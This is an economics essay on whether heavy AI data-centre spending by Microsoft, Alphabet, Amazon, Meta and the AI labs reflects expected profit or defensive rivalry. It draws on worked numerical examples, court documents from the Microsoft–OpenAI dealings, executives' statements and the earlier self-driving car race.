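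This test does not separate productivity from rivalry. The calculation uses each company's own capex and its own starting point, so the five results must average about 2.7 when weighted by 2022 capex. A company that expected to be the only survivor would expect to inherit its rivals' customers, so it would want many more data centres even if AI did not improve.

In an extreme case, companies might invest heavily in something they would prefer nobody to achieve. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. In the model, companies race when the market is above a critical size, even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

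For example, in the earlier notation, suppose a company is worth 100 if nobody succeeds, 90 if it succeeds and 20 if a rival does. Success would lower its value by 10, so the stand-alone return is negative. But if a rival is otherwise certain to succeed, winning leaves the company worth 70 more than losing would. The company could therefore spend heavily on the race even though it would prefer that nobody could succeed.

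### What a figure of 1.5 means

If companies invest 1.5 times the efficient level, a third of their spending is excess, because 0.5 ÷ 1.5 is one third. If they invest three times that level, two thirds is excess. If the ratio of 1.5 applied to the June forecast of $755 billion for 2026, about $250 billion would be excess.

That third is not the defensive share, because the efficient level is what would be best for society, while the defensive share depends on what each company would lose to a rival. The simple contest below illustrates the difference. In each column, five companies compete, one is certain to win, and winning is worth 100 more than losing. The columns differ only in how much each company would be worth if nobody succeeded.

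| | New companies | Companies with some business to lose | Companies with a lot to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value if the company succeeds first | 100 | 100 | 110 |
| Value if nobody succeeds | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| Value if a rival succeeds first | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Spending per company | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Stand-alone return | 20 | 16 | 2 |
| Defensive value | 0 | 4 | 18 |
| Defensive share | 0% | 20% | 90% |

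A company that stays out is certain to lose, while one that spends 16 gets a one in five chance of winning, which is worth 20 in every column. In all three cases the companies spend 80 in total, and almost all of it is excess because the money only decides which of them wins. But the defensive share ranges from nothing to 90%, so an economist could not use total spending to tell the cases apart, however accurately they measured it.

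Much of the excess investment can come from companies with nothing to defend. An article in the Stanford Economic Review (2026) applies to AI the "business-stealing effect" described by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, in which companies ignore the profit that their products take from rivals. As a result, they may replace AI models before people have had much use out of them. A new lab that did this would be overinvesting without defending anything, though it would give its rivals a reason to invest defensively.

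Spending can also be defensive without being excessive. Customers often gain much more from a technology than they pay for it, so companies seeking only profit may invest too little. Fear of rivals could then push spending closer to the efficient level. A large part of frontier AI spending could therefore be defensive even if companies are not overinvesting.

Companies can overinvest and still make money. In the contest between new companies, each makes an average profit of 4, although together they waste most of the prize.

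The estimate of 1.5 also assumes that a few companies will take most of the market. Company accounts and deals help set the size of the effect, but they do not establish that the companies are competing for that kind of market. If many suppliers could make good profits from AI, the true figure would be lower. Wachter and Wachter's result has a similar weakness, because it assumes that the spending creates enough value to pay for itself. Both papers assume a motive for the spending and estimate what follows from it.

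### Cheap money and missing customers

High spending could also reflect cheap financing. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, argues that AI can produce a rational but fragile boom in which high share prices support rapid investment. Such a boom could occur even if companies did not fear one another.

Wachter and Wachter's estimate of a 2.7-fold rise in productivity would be too high if the return that investors require had fallen. If it had fallen from 15% to 10%, the last dollar invested would have to bring in only 35 cents a year instead of 40, and the implied rise in productivity would be 2.2-fold. Wachter and Wachter argue that the required return has, if anything, gone up, because AI makes the future more uncertain. Wang and Chen describe a similar difficulty with share prices. A high price may be a mistake, or the analyst may have misjudged the risk or left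 out some chance of growth, and the analyst cannot tell which from the price alone.

Even if companies are right about what AI will be able to do, the resulting rise in productivity might also fail to produce the revenue they expect. Rungcharoenkitkul (2026), in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, points out that large-scale automation would shift income from workers to investment and could shrink the consumer market that AI companies need. In a simulation for the BIS's annual report, this makes economic growth rise at first and then fall below its usual 2% a year. Wachter and Wachter's model leaves out this possibility because its AI companies can always sell what they produce.

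A fall in spending would not settle the dispute, because it would fit both accounts. Wachter and Wachter's model predicts that capex would drop to what is needed for replacements if AI stopped improving. In Rungcharoenkitkul's model, disappointing revenue would also cut spending, probably faster because of the debt. More useful evidence would come from a company that kept spending heavily after its own expected revenue had fallen, while its rivals were still making progress.

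## Evidence on the motives of AI companies

Models of total spending rest on assumptions about why companies invest. Internal documents give more direct evidence, and the fullest public set concerns Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. These documents come from the US Justice Department's antitrust case against Google and a lawsuit by OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk against the company, its chief executive Sam Altman and Microsoft. The technology news site GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents from Musk's case, which went to trial in spring 2026. It noted that they are a partial record, filed to support his claims.

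### Microsoft's early doubts about OpenAI

When OpenAI announced its founding in December 2015, it listed Amazon's cloud business, AWS, among its donors. Within hours, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked his team whether anyone had invited Microsoft. The next year Microsoft won OpenAI's business from AWS by offering a large discount on computing. Microsoft's slides from August 2016 listed ordinary commercial reasons for the deal, such as attracting developers and gaining a well-known customer for its cloud business, Azure. Nadella later testified, as Quartz reported, that the arrangement was commercial from the beginning and that Microsoft expected publicity in return.

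In August 2017 Altman asked for much more computing, worth about $300 million at list price, to train a system that could play the video game Dota 2. The emails that followed ran until January 2018, and the court released them during the trial. According to Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn't impressed by OpenAI's early work* (2026), Nadella could not tell how OpenAI's research would help Microsoft get ahead. Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, had visited OpenAI and seen no immediate breakthrough. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft as a supplier of interchangeable chips.

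The same executives worried about losing OpenAI to Amazon. Jason Zander, who helped run the cloud business, wrote that his "worst case scenario" was OpenAI leaving for AWS, criticising Microsoft in public and then sharing a big invention with its competitors. Scott had a similar fear but was not sure that preventing this was worth the price. Microsoft turned down the Dota 2 request, and OpenAI took the work to Google. So Microsoft saw some defensive value in keeping OpenAI, but less than OpenAI was asking it to pay.

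### Google's lead and the first billion

By the summer of 2019 Microsoft had changed its mind about a deal with OpenAI. In the email exchange *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), Scott wrote that he had looked into how far Microsoft was behind Google and "got very, very worried". Microsoft had needed about six months to train its own copy of BERT-large, a Google language model, even though it had Google's design. Google had already had the model for at least six months by then. Scott judged Microsoft to be several years behind in the scale of its machine learning, and he saw the effects in Google's products, including a recent rise of 10 percentage points in one measure of how well Google Search answered questions. Nadella replied that the email explained why he wanted the OpenAI deal, and he copied in the chief financial officer, Amy Hood.

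That month Scott and Hood asked the board to approve a $1 billion investment. According to GeekWire, their memo expressed the same fear, that Google had pulled ahead and Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" its results. But they also argued on commercial grounds that Azure needed a customer working at the frontier of AI, because serving one would teach Microsoft what infrastructure to build. In July, Hood added that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would earn far more from Azure than from its share of OpenAI's profits, which OpenAI had capped.

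Confino (2024), in *A 2019 email from Microsoft's CTO to CEO Satya Nadella*, credits the email exchange with starting Microsoft's AI investment. That may be right, but the terms had also improved since 2018. OpenAI had set up a company that could pay investors, and Microsoft would get exclusive cloud rights, a commercial licence to the technology and an option to invest a second billion dollars. Since the competitive threat and the expected return both grew between the refusal and the deal, the record does not show which one changed Microsoft's decision.

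Fear of Google was also a reason for Microsoft to spend on AI in general, not on OpenAI in particular. Bill Gates wanted the company to build its own models instead. Nadella and Scott chose OpenAI because they judged its research on large language models more likely to succeed.

### The IBM email and the $92 billion target

In April 2022, as Microsoft prepared to invest another $10 billion in OpenAI, Nadella wrote in an internal email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had let Microsoft supply the operating system for its personal computer in the 1980s, and Microsoft ended up with the more valuable business. According to GeekWire's report of his testimony, Microsoft could not afford to build separate supercomputers for itself and OpenAI, so it was diverting scarce computing power from its own AI teams and coming to depend heavily on OpenAI.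 Nadella wanted to make sure that Microsoft had access to OpenAI's technology and kept building its own expertise.

The feared rival in this email is OpenAI itself. Investing in OpenAI made it more likely to succeed, so the deal could not have had preemptive value against it. The deal instead gave Microsoft insurance, because Microsoft would still have rights to OpenAI's models if OpenAI became the more important company. The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become 'the next IBM.'* calls the deal a bet on survival and perhaps the largest financial hedge in corporate history. The email is evidence that Nadella feared dependence, but it does not show that he thought Microsoft would fail without the deal. The deal was also more than a financial hedge, because Microsoft could put the models into its own products.

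Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made the financial case in a January 2023 memo to the board, which projected a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) describes the $92 billion as a goal in Microsoft's planning documents. A footnote provided for the return to increase by 20% a year from 2025, which would roughly double it in four years. Nadella testified that the return could just as easily have been zero.

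A simple estimate assumes that Microsoft would receive either $92 billion after ten years or nothing, and ignores the increases. If Microsoft required a return of 10% a year, the $92 billion was worth about $35 billion in 2023, and the investment needed a 37% chance of success to break even. At a required return of 15%, it needed a 57% chance. An optimistic but sensible board could therefore have approved the deal for profit alone, particularly since the estimate leaves out Azure's revenue. Microsoft also looked for evidence of demand first. Mira Murati, then a senior OpenAI executive, testified that Altman had told her OpenAI needed to reach $100 million in revenue to keep Microsoft investing.

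The projection does not estimate what Microsoft would have lost if Google or Amazon had become OpenAI's partner instead. A finance team can forecast contract revenue more easily than it can estimate an avoided loss, so a board paper may understate defensive value even when the board cares about it.

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and hundreds of staff threatened to leave. Microsoft prepared to hire them all, which it estimated would cost about $25 billion, nearly twice its investment in OpenAI. Nadella said in a deposition that the worst outcome would have been for these people to join the competition. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud* reports that he wanted to keep Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman from going to Google or xAI, or starting a new company. This is the strongest evidence of a defensive motive in the record,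 but Microsoft was also protecting its stake in OpenAI and the products it had built on OpenAI's models.

These documents explain how Microsoft entered the race better than they explain its current budget. Its total investment of $13 billion in OpenAI, made over several years, is less than a tenth of the $170 billion in capital expenditure it expects for 2026 alone. A Microsoft executive testified that spending related to OpenAI, including data centres and running costs, would pass $100 billion by June 2026, but no comparable set of emails explains the decisions behind that later spending.

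### What executives tell investors

Most of the evidence for the years of heavy spending consists of public statements. In July 2024, on Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024), an analyst asked chief executive Sundar Pichai whether the industry might be overbuilding and what return Alphabet expected. Pichai gave no figure but said that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting".

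This sounds like fear of rivals, but a company with no rivals could say the same. Suppose a company has to order servers before it knows how many its customers will need. A server costs 10 and brings in 30 if a customer uses it. If no customer does, the company can still put it to other work worth 6. Having one server too few costs the company 20 in lost profit, while having one too many costs it 4. It should therefore keep ordering until the chance that the last server goes unused reaches

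20 ÷ (20 + 4) = 83%.

A monopolist following this rule would expect to have spare servers most of the time. Suppose a company short of servers also risks losing existing business if a rival makes a breakthrough, which adds 10 to the average cost of each missing server. The figure then rises to 30 ÷ 34, or 88%. Underinvesting is the greater risk in both cases, so we can't tell from the statement how much of the motive is defensive. Pichai's main supporting argument, that Alphabet could use any surplus infrastructure elsewhere, concerns the cost of each surplus server (the 4) and has nothing to do with competitors. But he also said that not being "at the front" would have much more significant downsides, which fits a defensive motive better.

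Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a similar comparison in September 2025. *It's not just Sam Altman warning about an AI bubble* (Lazarus, 2025) reports that he accepted Meta might misspend "a couple hundred billion dollars", but thought it would be worse to plan for superintelligence (AI that outperforms people) in five years and have it arrive in three. If he gave the early date a 20% chance and expected to waste $200 billion if it was wrong, building early would make sense only if being late would cost Meta more than $800 billion (0.2 × 800 = 0.8 × 200). At even odds, the loss from being late would have to exceed $200 billion.

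Zuckerberg did not say how much of that loss would come from Meta's existing business. His reason was that AI would enable the most new products and create the most value in history, so he was at least partly describing a gain that Meta might miss. In the earlier notation, he was comparing W with L, a comparison that combines the profit incentive with the loss to a rival. In August 2026 he told Axios (*Zuckerberg*, 2026) that he worried more about centralised control of AI than about the other risks people discuss. That concern is a reason to want several strong AI companies, but it is also convenient for a company trying to catch up.

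Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, has argued mostly from expected profit. In a letter to shareholders that Amazon summarised in April 2026, he wrote that the company was not investing about $200 billion "on a hunch", since customers had already committed to a substantial part of the computing capacity AWS would build that year. He also called the market a "land rush" and said Amazon was investing to be the leader. That phrase suggests a defensive motive too, because people hurry in a land rush for fear that others will claim the land first.

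In October an analyst asked Jassy how much capex Amazon's growth would require. Fitzgerald quotes him as saying that it might be more convenient to spread the spending over 25 years, but "that's not the world that we live in". Jassy evidently sees some benefit in going slower. He did not say whether customers or competitors prevent that.

All three executives were justifying large budgets and had reason to choose arguments that would reassure investors or the public. Nadella had put the defensive case more bluntly, telling Fortune (2024) that when the technology changes, a company with nothing relevant to offer has "no God-given right to exist".

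### The labs' founding argument

OpenAI and Anthropic began with little business to defend, but their founders had reason to keep up with rivals because they thought it mattered who developed powerful AI. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was probably impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, has argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers focused on safety should be at the frontier, and that some safety research requires the most capable models.

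This is a defensive argument about the world's interests instead of a company's profits. Suppose a founder values a future without very powerful AI at 100, one in which a careful lab builds it first at 90, and one in which a careless lab does at 20. Starting a careful lab can then be worthwhile if it reduces the careless lab's chance of success. Leaving out insurance and cost, the founder's gain is

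−10p + 80(q − q′).

If the new lab has a 40% chance of succeeding first, it makes matters worse unless it cuts the careless lab's chance by more than 5 percentage points. The founder gains 12 if the careless lab's chance falls from 50% to 30%, but loses 8 if the new competition makes the careless lab hurry and its chance rises to 55%.

A careful lab might also do some good without winning, by developing safety methods that others copy or by influencing laws. This insurance value is more a reason to stay close to the frontier than to be first.

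The founders' argument is hard to test because several labs can use it against one another. Musk helped found OpenAI as an alternative to Google, then left and started xAI. Anthropic's founders also left OpenAI. If each group considers itself the careful one, every new lab is another rival for the others to worry about. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI tried to limit this problem by promising to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival qualified.

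AI founders who don't care about profit still have to raise money from investors who want a return. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, testified, "If there is no funding, there is no big computer." In February 2021 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to Microsoft that he wanted to make the company "a bunch of money as quickly as we can". A lab's budget therefore reflects its investors' hopes for a return as well as its founders' reasons for starting it.

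The labs also have more business to lose than they did a few years ago. According to Jassy's letter, OpenAI and Anthropic were each reportedly approaching $30 billion in annual revenue by the spring of 2026. A competitor's better model could take some of that business away, so the ordinary defensive motive of protecting revenue is probably becoming more important to them.

### Contracts and revenue

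Companies' actions are usually better evidence of their motives than their statements. The strongest evidence for the profit motive is that customers are paying for the new data centres. Google Cloud's third-quarter revenue rose 103% in a year to $30.7 billion, with an operating profit of $11.1 billion, according to a Chinese report on the results (罗, 2026, *Alphabet盘后跌超9%*). Growth had been 82% in the previous quarter (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). Azure grew by 48%, and Microsoft expects slightly faster growth in the next quarter. Microsoft's Amy Hood told analysts that demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Amazon expects to be short of capacity through 2027.

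Oracle's plans are also consistent with building to fill its orders. In October it told investors that it expects capex to fall and free cash flow to exceed $30 billion in its 2029 fiscal year. A company that was mainly matching its rivals' spending would find it harder to predict when its own would fall, though Oracle may change its plans.

The contracts are less reassuring than the revenue, because a few AI labs signed many of the largest. Microsoft's backlog of signed business grew by about $286 billion, or 73%, in the year to September, reaching $677 billion. OpenAI agreed during that period to spend $250 billion on Azure, which could explain most of the increase if Microsoft counts the whole commitment. Amazon's letter likewise gives OpenAI's commitment of more than $100 billion as its main example. Because of circular financing, such commitments are weaker evidence of demand than a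 contract with a bank or a retailer would be.

A contract can also have defensive value to the company that signs it. Zander's emails show that Microsoft worried about where OpenAI would take its business, as well as about the revenue. Customers may have defensive motives too. For example, a bank might pay for AI mainly because other banks are doing so. The cloud company would then be investing for profit, but its income would depend on its customers' fear of each other.

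Alphabet's results suggest that it has reason to invest in AI both to protect its existing business and to win new revenue. Revenue from search and related services grew by 12% in the third quarter, down from 17% in the second and 19% in the first, and some investors feared that AI was taking business away from search. Third-quarter search revenue, at $63.4 billion, was still about twice Google Cloud's, and the same chips can serve both businesses.

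### Apple and Meta

Apple is the most obvious exception to the boom. It spent about $13 billion on capex in its 2025 fiscal year, compared with $91 billion at Alphabet and $72 billion at Meta in the calendar year. In January 2026 it agreed to use Google's Gemini models as a basis for its AI features, including a new version of Siri.

Apple has not spent heavily on AI, which is evidence against the idea that fear of AI drives every large technology company to do so. Its restraint fits well with the view that companies spend when they expect to profit. Apple does not rent out computing power, so it has no cloud customers waiting for capacity, and buying access to a model costs it much less than competing to build one.

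But Apple may also have less to fear. People need a device to use an AI system, whoever makes the model, and several suppliers want to be on the iPhone. If one lab drew ahead, Apple could probably license that lab's model. In the earlier notation, S − L is small for Apple, and spending heavily would not reduce the loss by much. A company in that position would make few defensive investments even if fear of rivals drove most of the spending at other companies. Apple's position would change if a rival's AI system came with a new device that replaced the phone.

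Cloud demand cannot explain much of Meta's spending either. Meta earns ordinary returns from using AI to choose posts and advertisements, and it expects to profit from Muse, its new AI model. Muse is expensive to run, but Meta expects to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. Even so, Meta's spending is easier to explain if it is partly defensive. Meta reaches most of its users through phones that run Apple's or Google's software, and an AI assistant it does not control could also come between it and its users.

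The difference could equally come from the people in charge. Zuckerberg may expect more from AI than Apple's managers do. He also controls a majority of Meta's shareholder votes, so he can spend more freely than most chief executives. His voting control makes fear of dismissal an unlikely explanation for Meta's budget, but empire-building remains a possible one.

### After DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best public model and reportedly cost far less to train. Investors wondered whether AI companies would still need so many chips, and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in a day. The hyperscalers did not cut back. Meta spent $72 billion in 2025, compared with the $60–65 billion it had planned around the time of R1's release. Alphabet had planned about $75 billion and spent $91 billion, and Amazon had planned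 about $100 billion and spent $132 billion. In March, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the world would need more computing, according to Madrona's *Inside Microsoft's AI Bet* (2025).

Cheaper AI can increase the demand for chips if it leads customers to use enough more AI. Suppose the computing needed for each answer falls by 90% and the price falls with it. If every 1% fall in price raises use by about 1.3%, customers request about 20 times as many answers and the demand for computing doubles. If use rises by only 0.7% for each 1%, they request five times as many and the demand for computing halves. Companies that expected the stronger response therefore had a good profit motive to keep building.

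DeepSeek gave the leading AI companies another rival to fear, but it also weakened one defensive reason to spend. If a company with fewer chips can nearly match the leaders, having more chips does not keep rivals out, so the preemptive value of spending should have fallen. Its insurance value could have risen or fallen, because the leaders faced another serious rival but could also learn from DeepSeek's published methods. Their continued spending fits expected profit or insurance better than an attempt to keep rivals out.

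Companies order equipment and start construction many months ahead, so some of the 2025 spending had little to do with this. The increases they announced later in the year are better evidence of their motives than the totals.

### Spending plans that move together

If companies are watching each other, we might expect them to raise their budgets at about the same time. Fitzgerald recorded the companies' spending guidance for 2026 on three dates.

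| Capex guidance for 2026, $ billions | January | July | October | Change in midpoint, January to July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 | +10% |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 | +11% |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 | +10% |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (Fitzgerald's estimate) | 175 | 170 | +25% |

The first three companies raised their plans by almost exactly the same percentage. But Amazon's whole increase was due to higher memory chip prices, as Fortune (2026) reported in July. The other companies buy memory too, so higher prices could have raised all the budgets without any company planning more data centres. Good news about demand would also have affected all the companies at once. Similar increases are therefore weak evidence that companies are reacting to each other, and dollar figures are a poor measure of how much capacity they want.

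The changes between July and October had little in common. Meta raised the bottom of its range, Microsoft lowered its figure because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, and Amazon and Alphabet changed nothing.

The companies' responses to falling share prices provide a little more evidence about their motives. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day after it missed forecasts for revenue and earnings, and Amazon's fell about 7%, but both companies kept to their investment plans. If executives were investing mainly to please the stock market, they should have become more cautious. Their persistence fits either a strong belief in future profits or a fear of falling behind.

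### Stakes in rival labs

Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft all own parts of labs whose models compete with their own. Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI, worth roughly $135 billion, and agreed in 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Amazon had put $8 billion into Anthropic by the end of 2024. Alphabet owned about 14% of Anthropic in early 2025, although Google's Gemini models compete directly with Anthropic's Claude.

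Cloud companies' stakes in rival AI labs are evidence against the idea that they want to preempt those labs, since a company trying only to stop its rivals would not give them money. The stakes could still help preempt other cloud companies by keeping a lab's business away from them. They may also be good investments, or a way to win a large customer for computing.

A minority stake in an AI lab covers only part of the damage that the lab's success does to the investor's own business. Microsoft's 27% stake in OpenAI would fully offset such a loss only if OpenAI's value rose by at least 3.7 times the amount Microsoft lost. For example, if OpenAI's agents cost Microsoft $100 billion in office software, OpenAI would have to become $370 billion more valuable. With a 14% stake, the lab's gain would have to be about seven times the investor's loss. The right to use a lab's models can be worth more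 than the shares.

Microsoft's latest agreement with OpenAI fits this view, since it left Microsoft with a more secure claim on OpenAI's technology but less protection against other clouds. Fortune (2026) reported in April that OpenAI could now sell its products on every cloud, and Amazon quickly moved to offer them. Microsoft thus gave up exclusivity, the part of the deal most useful for holding off Amazon. It kept a licence to the technology until 2032. Under the old terms, Microsoft might have lost access to later models once OpenAI announced that it had reached AGI, and the new agreement ended that risk. Microsoft may not have preferred these terms, since OpenAI wanted more computing than one supplier could provide.

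Microsoft has also released three models of its own that compete with OpenAI's. This looks like protection against the dependence that worried Nadella in 2022. But the models may also save money, because a company that runs an assistant for millions of office workers can benefit from a cheaper model even if it trusts its supplier.

### Observations that would separate the motives

Most of this conduct fits both motives because good news about AI tends to raise both expected profits and the threat from rivals. Events that change only one of these would provide better evidence.

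| Observation | If expected profit drives the spending | If defence drives the spending |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems delay a rival's data centres | The company spends as planned, or more | The company spends less |
| The company's own customers cancel orders while rivals' models improve | New orders for equipment fall | New orders hold up |
| The company gets a secure long-term licence to a leading model | It trains its own models only if that is cheaper or they sell | It cuts its own training sharply |
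| Board papers describe what happens without the investment | The existing business stays about the same | The existing business shrinks as rivals succeed |

Microsoft's late deliveries in 2026 were an event of the first type, since they reduced its capacity for reasons unrelated to demand. But the cut was only $5 billion out of $175 billion, too small to provide much evidence. A larger delay would also send some customers to competitors. If a company dropped three defensive data centres because its rival was delayed, but added two to serve customers the rival had to turn away, its plans would fall by only one. A fall in a company's plans after a rival's delay would therefore be good evidence that rivalry matters, although career risk could also cause it. A rise would not rule out defensive value, because the extra demand could outweigh the defensive cuts.

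The second test requires data on new orders, because old commitments can keep capex high. Microsoft may be worth watching because its new commercial bookings were 12% lower in the third quarter than a year earlier, and its backlog was about the same as three months before. One quarter is weak evidence, especially when Azure's revenue is growing faster and customers still want more than Microsoft can supply.

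A licence affects training more than it affects the data centres that serve customers, so the third test needs separate spending figures for the two, which companies do not publish. Separate figures would also help in judging motives, because serving paying customers has an obvious commercial purpose, while a training run may be meant to earn new revenue, to keep up with a rival or both.

Board papers would be the most direct evidence if they valued the investment using a realistic forecast of what rivals would do. Such a paper would show that defensive value was decisive if it found that the existing business would shrink without the investment, and that the project would fail the company's normal profit test if preventing that loss were not counted as a benefit. No such paper has become public for the 2025 or 2026 budgets. The nearest equivalent is Scott and Hood's June 2019 memo to Microsoft's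 board, which concerned only $1 billion.

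## The race to build self-driving cars

Nobody knows yet how today's AI spending will turn out, but an earlier race with similar motives is largely over. Around 2016, Uber and several large carmakers began spending heavily on self-driving cars, partly because they feared that Google would get there first. By the end of 2024, Uber, Ford, Volkswagen and General Motors (GM) had all closed or given away their driverless taxi programmes, while Google's kept growing. Their experience offers rough evidence of whether the companies feared the right thing and how long fear can sustain spending.

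### Uber's fear of Google

Google began working on self-driving cars in 2009, and in 2016 the project became Waymo, a separate company under Google's parent, Alphabet. Google was also an early investor in Uber. *Who Will Build the Next Great Car Company?* (Griffith, 2016) reports that Google's venture capital arm invested $258 million in 2013, before either company had moved into the other's business.

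Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, saw early that a rival's self-driving cars could threaten the company. Business Insider's *Travis Kalanick says Uber needs self-driving cars* reports that he told a conference that Uber, then five years old, could itself be disrupted, and that he thought Google was furthest ahead. By then Uber had hired more than 40 specialists from Carnegie Mellon University's robotics programme. In an August 2016 interview, Business Insider's *Travis Kalanick on Uber's bet on self-driving cars*, he said that Uber had to be "tied for first at the least". If someone else got there first and ran a much cheaper or better service, he said, "then Uber is no longer a thing". He also told Bloomberg, in remarks quoted by the technology newsletter Stratechery, that Uber needed its own self-driving car as soon as Google's plans for ride-sharing became clear. He called the work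 "basically existential for us".

That August, Uber signed a $300 million deal with Volvo and bought Otto, a self-driving truck startup founded by former Google employees, for about $680 million. It was also spending $500 million on maps.

Kalanick argued almost entirely from what Uber would lose. He also assumed that coming second was worthless, which would mean that a programme like Uber's had no value as insurance unless it caught up with the leader. Jeff Holden, his head of product, was less strict. *Here's Why Uber Is So Aggressive and In a Hurry* (Kokalitcheva, 2016) reported that Holden thought Uber might not need to be the very first, but that a late start would still turn out badly.

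In 2017 Waymo sued Uber over trade secrets that it said Uber had obtained through Otto, and asked a court to halt some of Uber's work. Uber replied that this would impede its efforts "to remain a viable business", though its lawyers had a strong incentive to exaggerate the harm. Business Insider's *Uber isn't sure if it can 'remain a viable business'* compared the claim with an internal estimate that removing drivers would add at most five percentage points to Uber's long-term profit margin, and found the two hard to reconcile.

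They are easier to reconcile if we ask who else would have the technology. By Griffith's figures, Uber paid about 75% of its income to drivers, or $7.50 of a $10 fare. If a driverless trip cost $6, a rival with the only driverless cars could charge $7, make a dollar on each trip, and leave Uber unable to cover its drivers' pay. If both companies had such cars, competition would keep fares at about $7 or less, and passengers would get most of the saving. Uber could expect to gain little from having the technology but lose disastrously from being the only one without it, so the case for the programme was mostly defensive.

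Others were less alarmed by the same facts. Lyft, Uber's smaller American rival, argued that the market had room for more than one company. Stratechery wrote that Uber was far from doomed, because building a large fleet and getting government approval would take years, Uber was good at matching cars to passengers, and Google might not want to pay for the vehicles.

Uber's budget was also smaller than Kalanick's language suggests. In 2018 the company spent $457 million on self-driving cars and other experimental technology, about 4% of its revenue.

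### The carmakers follow

GM moved first among the large carmakers. It invested $500 million in Lyft and then, in March 2016, bought Cruise, a self-driving startup with about 40 employees, for a reported $1 billion. In its filings, GM gave the price of its controlling stake as $581 million. According to Griffith, the industry had hesitated for months until the Cruise deal. In May alone, Toyota formed a partnership with Uber, Volkswagen invested $300 million in the ride-hailing company Gett, Apple invested $1 billion in China's Didi Chuxing, and Fiat Chrysler agreed to work with Google on 100 driverless minivans.

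Executives gave Griffith two opposite reasons for anxiety. One did not want to get "iPod-ed like the music industry", a defensive motive for investing. Another's fear of repeating the merger of AOL and Time Warner, a famously expensive mistake, was a reason to stay out. Brian Johnson, a Barclays analyst, also noticed "almost an eagerness to show they're not dinosaurs", which sounds more like managers protecting their reputations with investors.

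The burst of deals after GM bought Cruise could reflect herding as well as defence. GM had inspected Cruise closely, so its decision to pay so much for so few engineers was evidence that the technology worked. The purchase also left one fewer good startup for everyone else to buy. But most of the May deals did not fund a self-driving programme. Volkswagen and Apple bought stakes in companies that would have passengers no matter who built the cars, and Fiat Chrysler became a supplier to Google, the rival that others feared. These deals were cheap ways to limit the damage of losing the race, and would have done little to stop Google.

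Ford chose to build, and in 2017 it began funding Argo AI, a startup whose founders came from Google's and Uber's self-driving teams. Volkswagen joined in 2020, contributing $1 billion in cash and a unit of its own valued at $1.6 billion. The table shows how the main programmes ended. The sums measure different things, so they don't show who spent most.

| Company | Programme | Reported money | End |
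|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Its own unit | About $680 million for Otto and $500 million for maps, plus yearly research | Handed to Aurora, December 2020 |
| Ford | Argo AI | $2.7 billion written off | Closed, October 2022 |
| Volkswagen | Argo AI | $1 billion in cash and a $1.6 billion unit | Closed, October 2022 |
| GM | Cruise | More than $10 billion in operating losses | Robotaxi funding stopped, December 2024 |

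Uber in effect paid to get rid of its unit. It gave the unit and $400 million to Aurora, another self-driving startup, in return for about a quarter of Aurora's shares. Lyft, which had started its own programme despite its earlier calm, sold it to a Toyota subsidiary for $550 million in 2021.

### Why they gave up

Ford's reasons for abandoning Argo AI are the clearest. *Ford and Volkswagen pull the plug on robocar unit Argo AI* (Naughton and Raymunt, 2022) reports that Ford expected to spend billions more and wait over five years for a return. Argo had looked for other investors and found none. Doubt had spread through the industry by then, and shares in companies such as Aurora had fallen about 80% that year. Ford had become less confident that anyone would succeed soon, so it had less to gain from continuing and less to fear from rivals.

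Delay can end a defensive programme even if the eventual threat stays the same. Take a carmaker that will lose $20 billion on the day a rival succeeds, and can avoid the whole loss by spending $1 billion a year until then. At a discount rate of 10%, the sums in today's money are:

| Years until a rival succeeds | Value of avoiding the loss | Cost of the programme |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $12.4 billion | $3.8 billion |
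| 10 | $7.7 billion | $6.1 billion |
| 20 | $3.0 billion | $8.5 billion |

The programme stops being worthwhile once success is more than about eleven and a half years away. In 2016 Kalanick called the threat "a years thing not a decade thing", and on that timescale heavy spending made sense. Six years later Ford's technology chief, Doug Field, said that building a robotaxi for dense cities would be harder than putting a man on the moon.

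Accidents also mattered, though less than the headlines suggested. An Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona in 2018, and Mathews (2024) writes in *With General Motors pulling the plug on Cruise* that Uber never regained trust. In October 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another vehicle had hit her. Regulators accused Cruise of withholding information and suspended its licence, and nearly all its senior managers left. But Uber kept its programme for more than two years after its accident, GM kept funding Cruise for more than a year, and Argo closed without any comparable disaster. The accidents pushed success further off and made it more expensive for the companies involved, which would have weakened any case for continuing.

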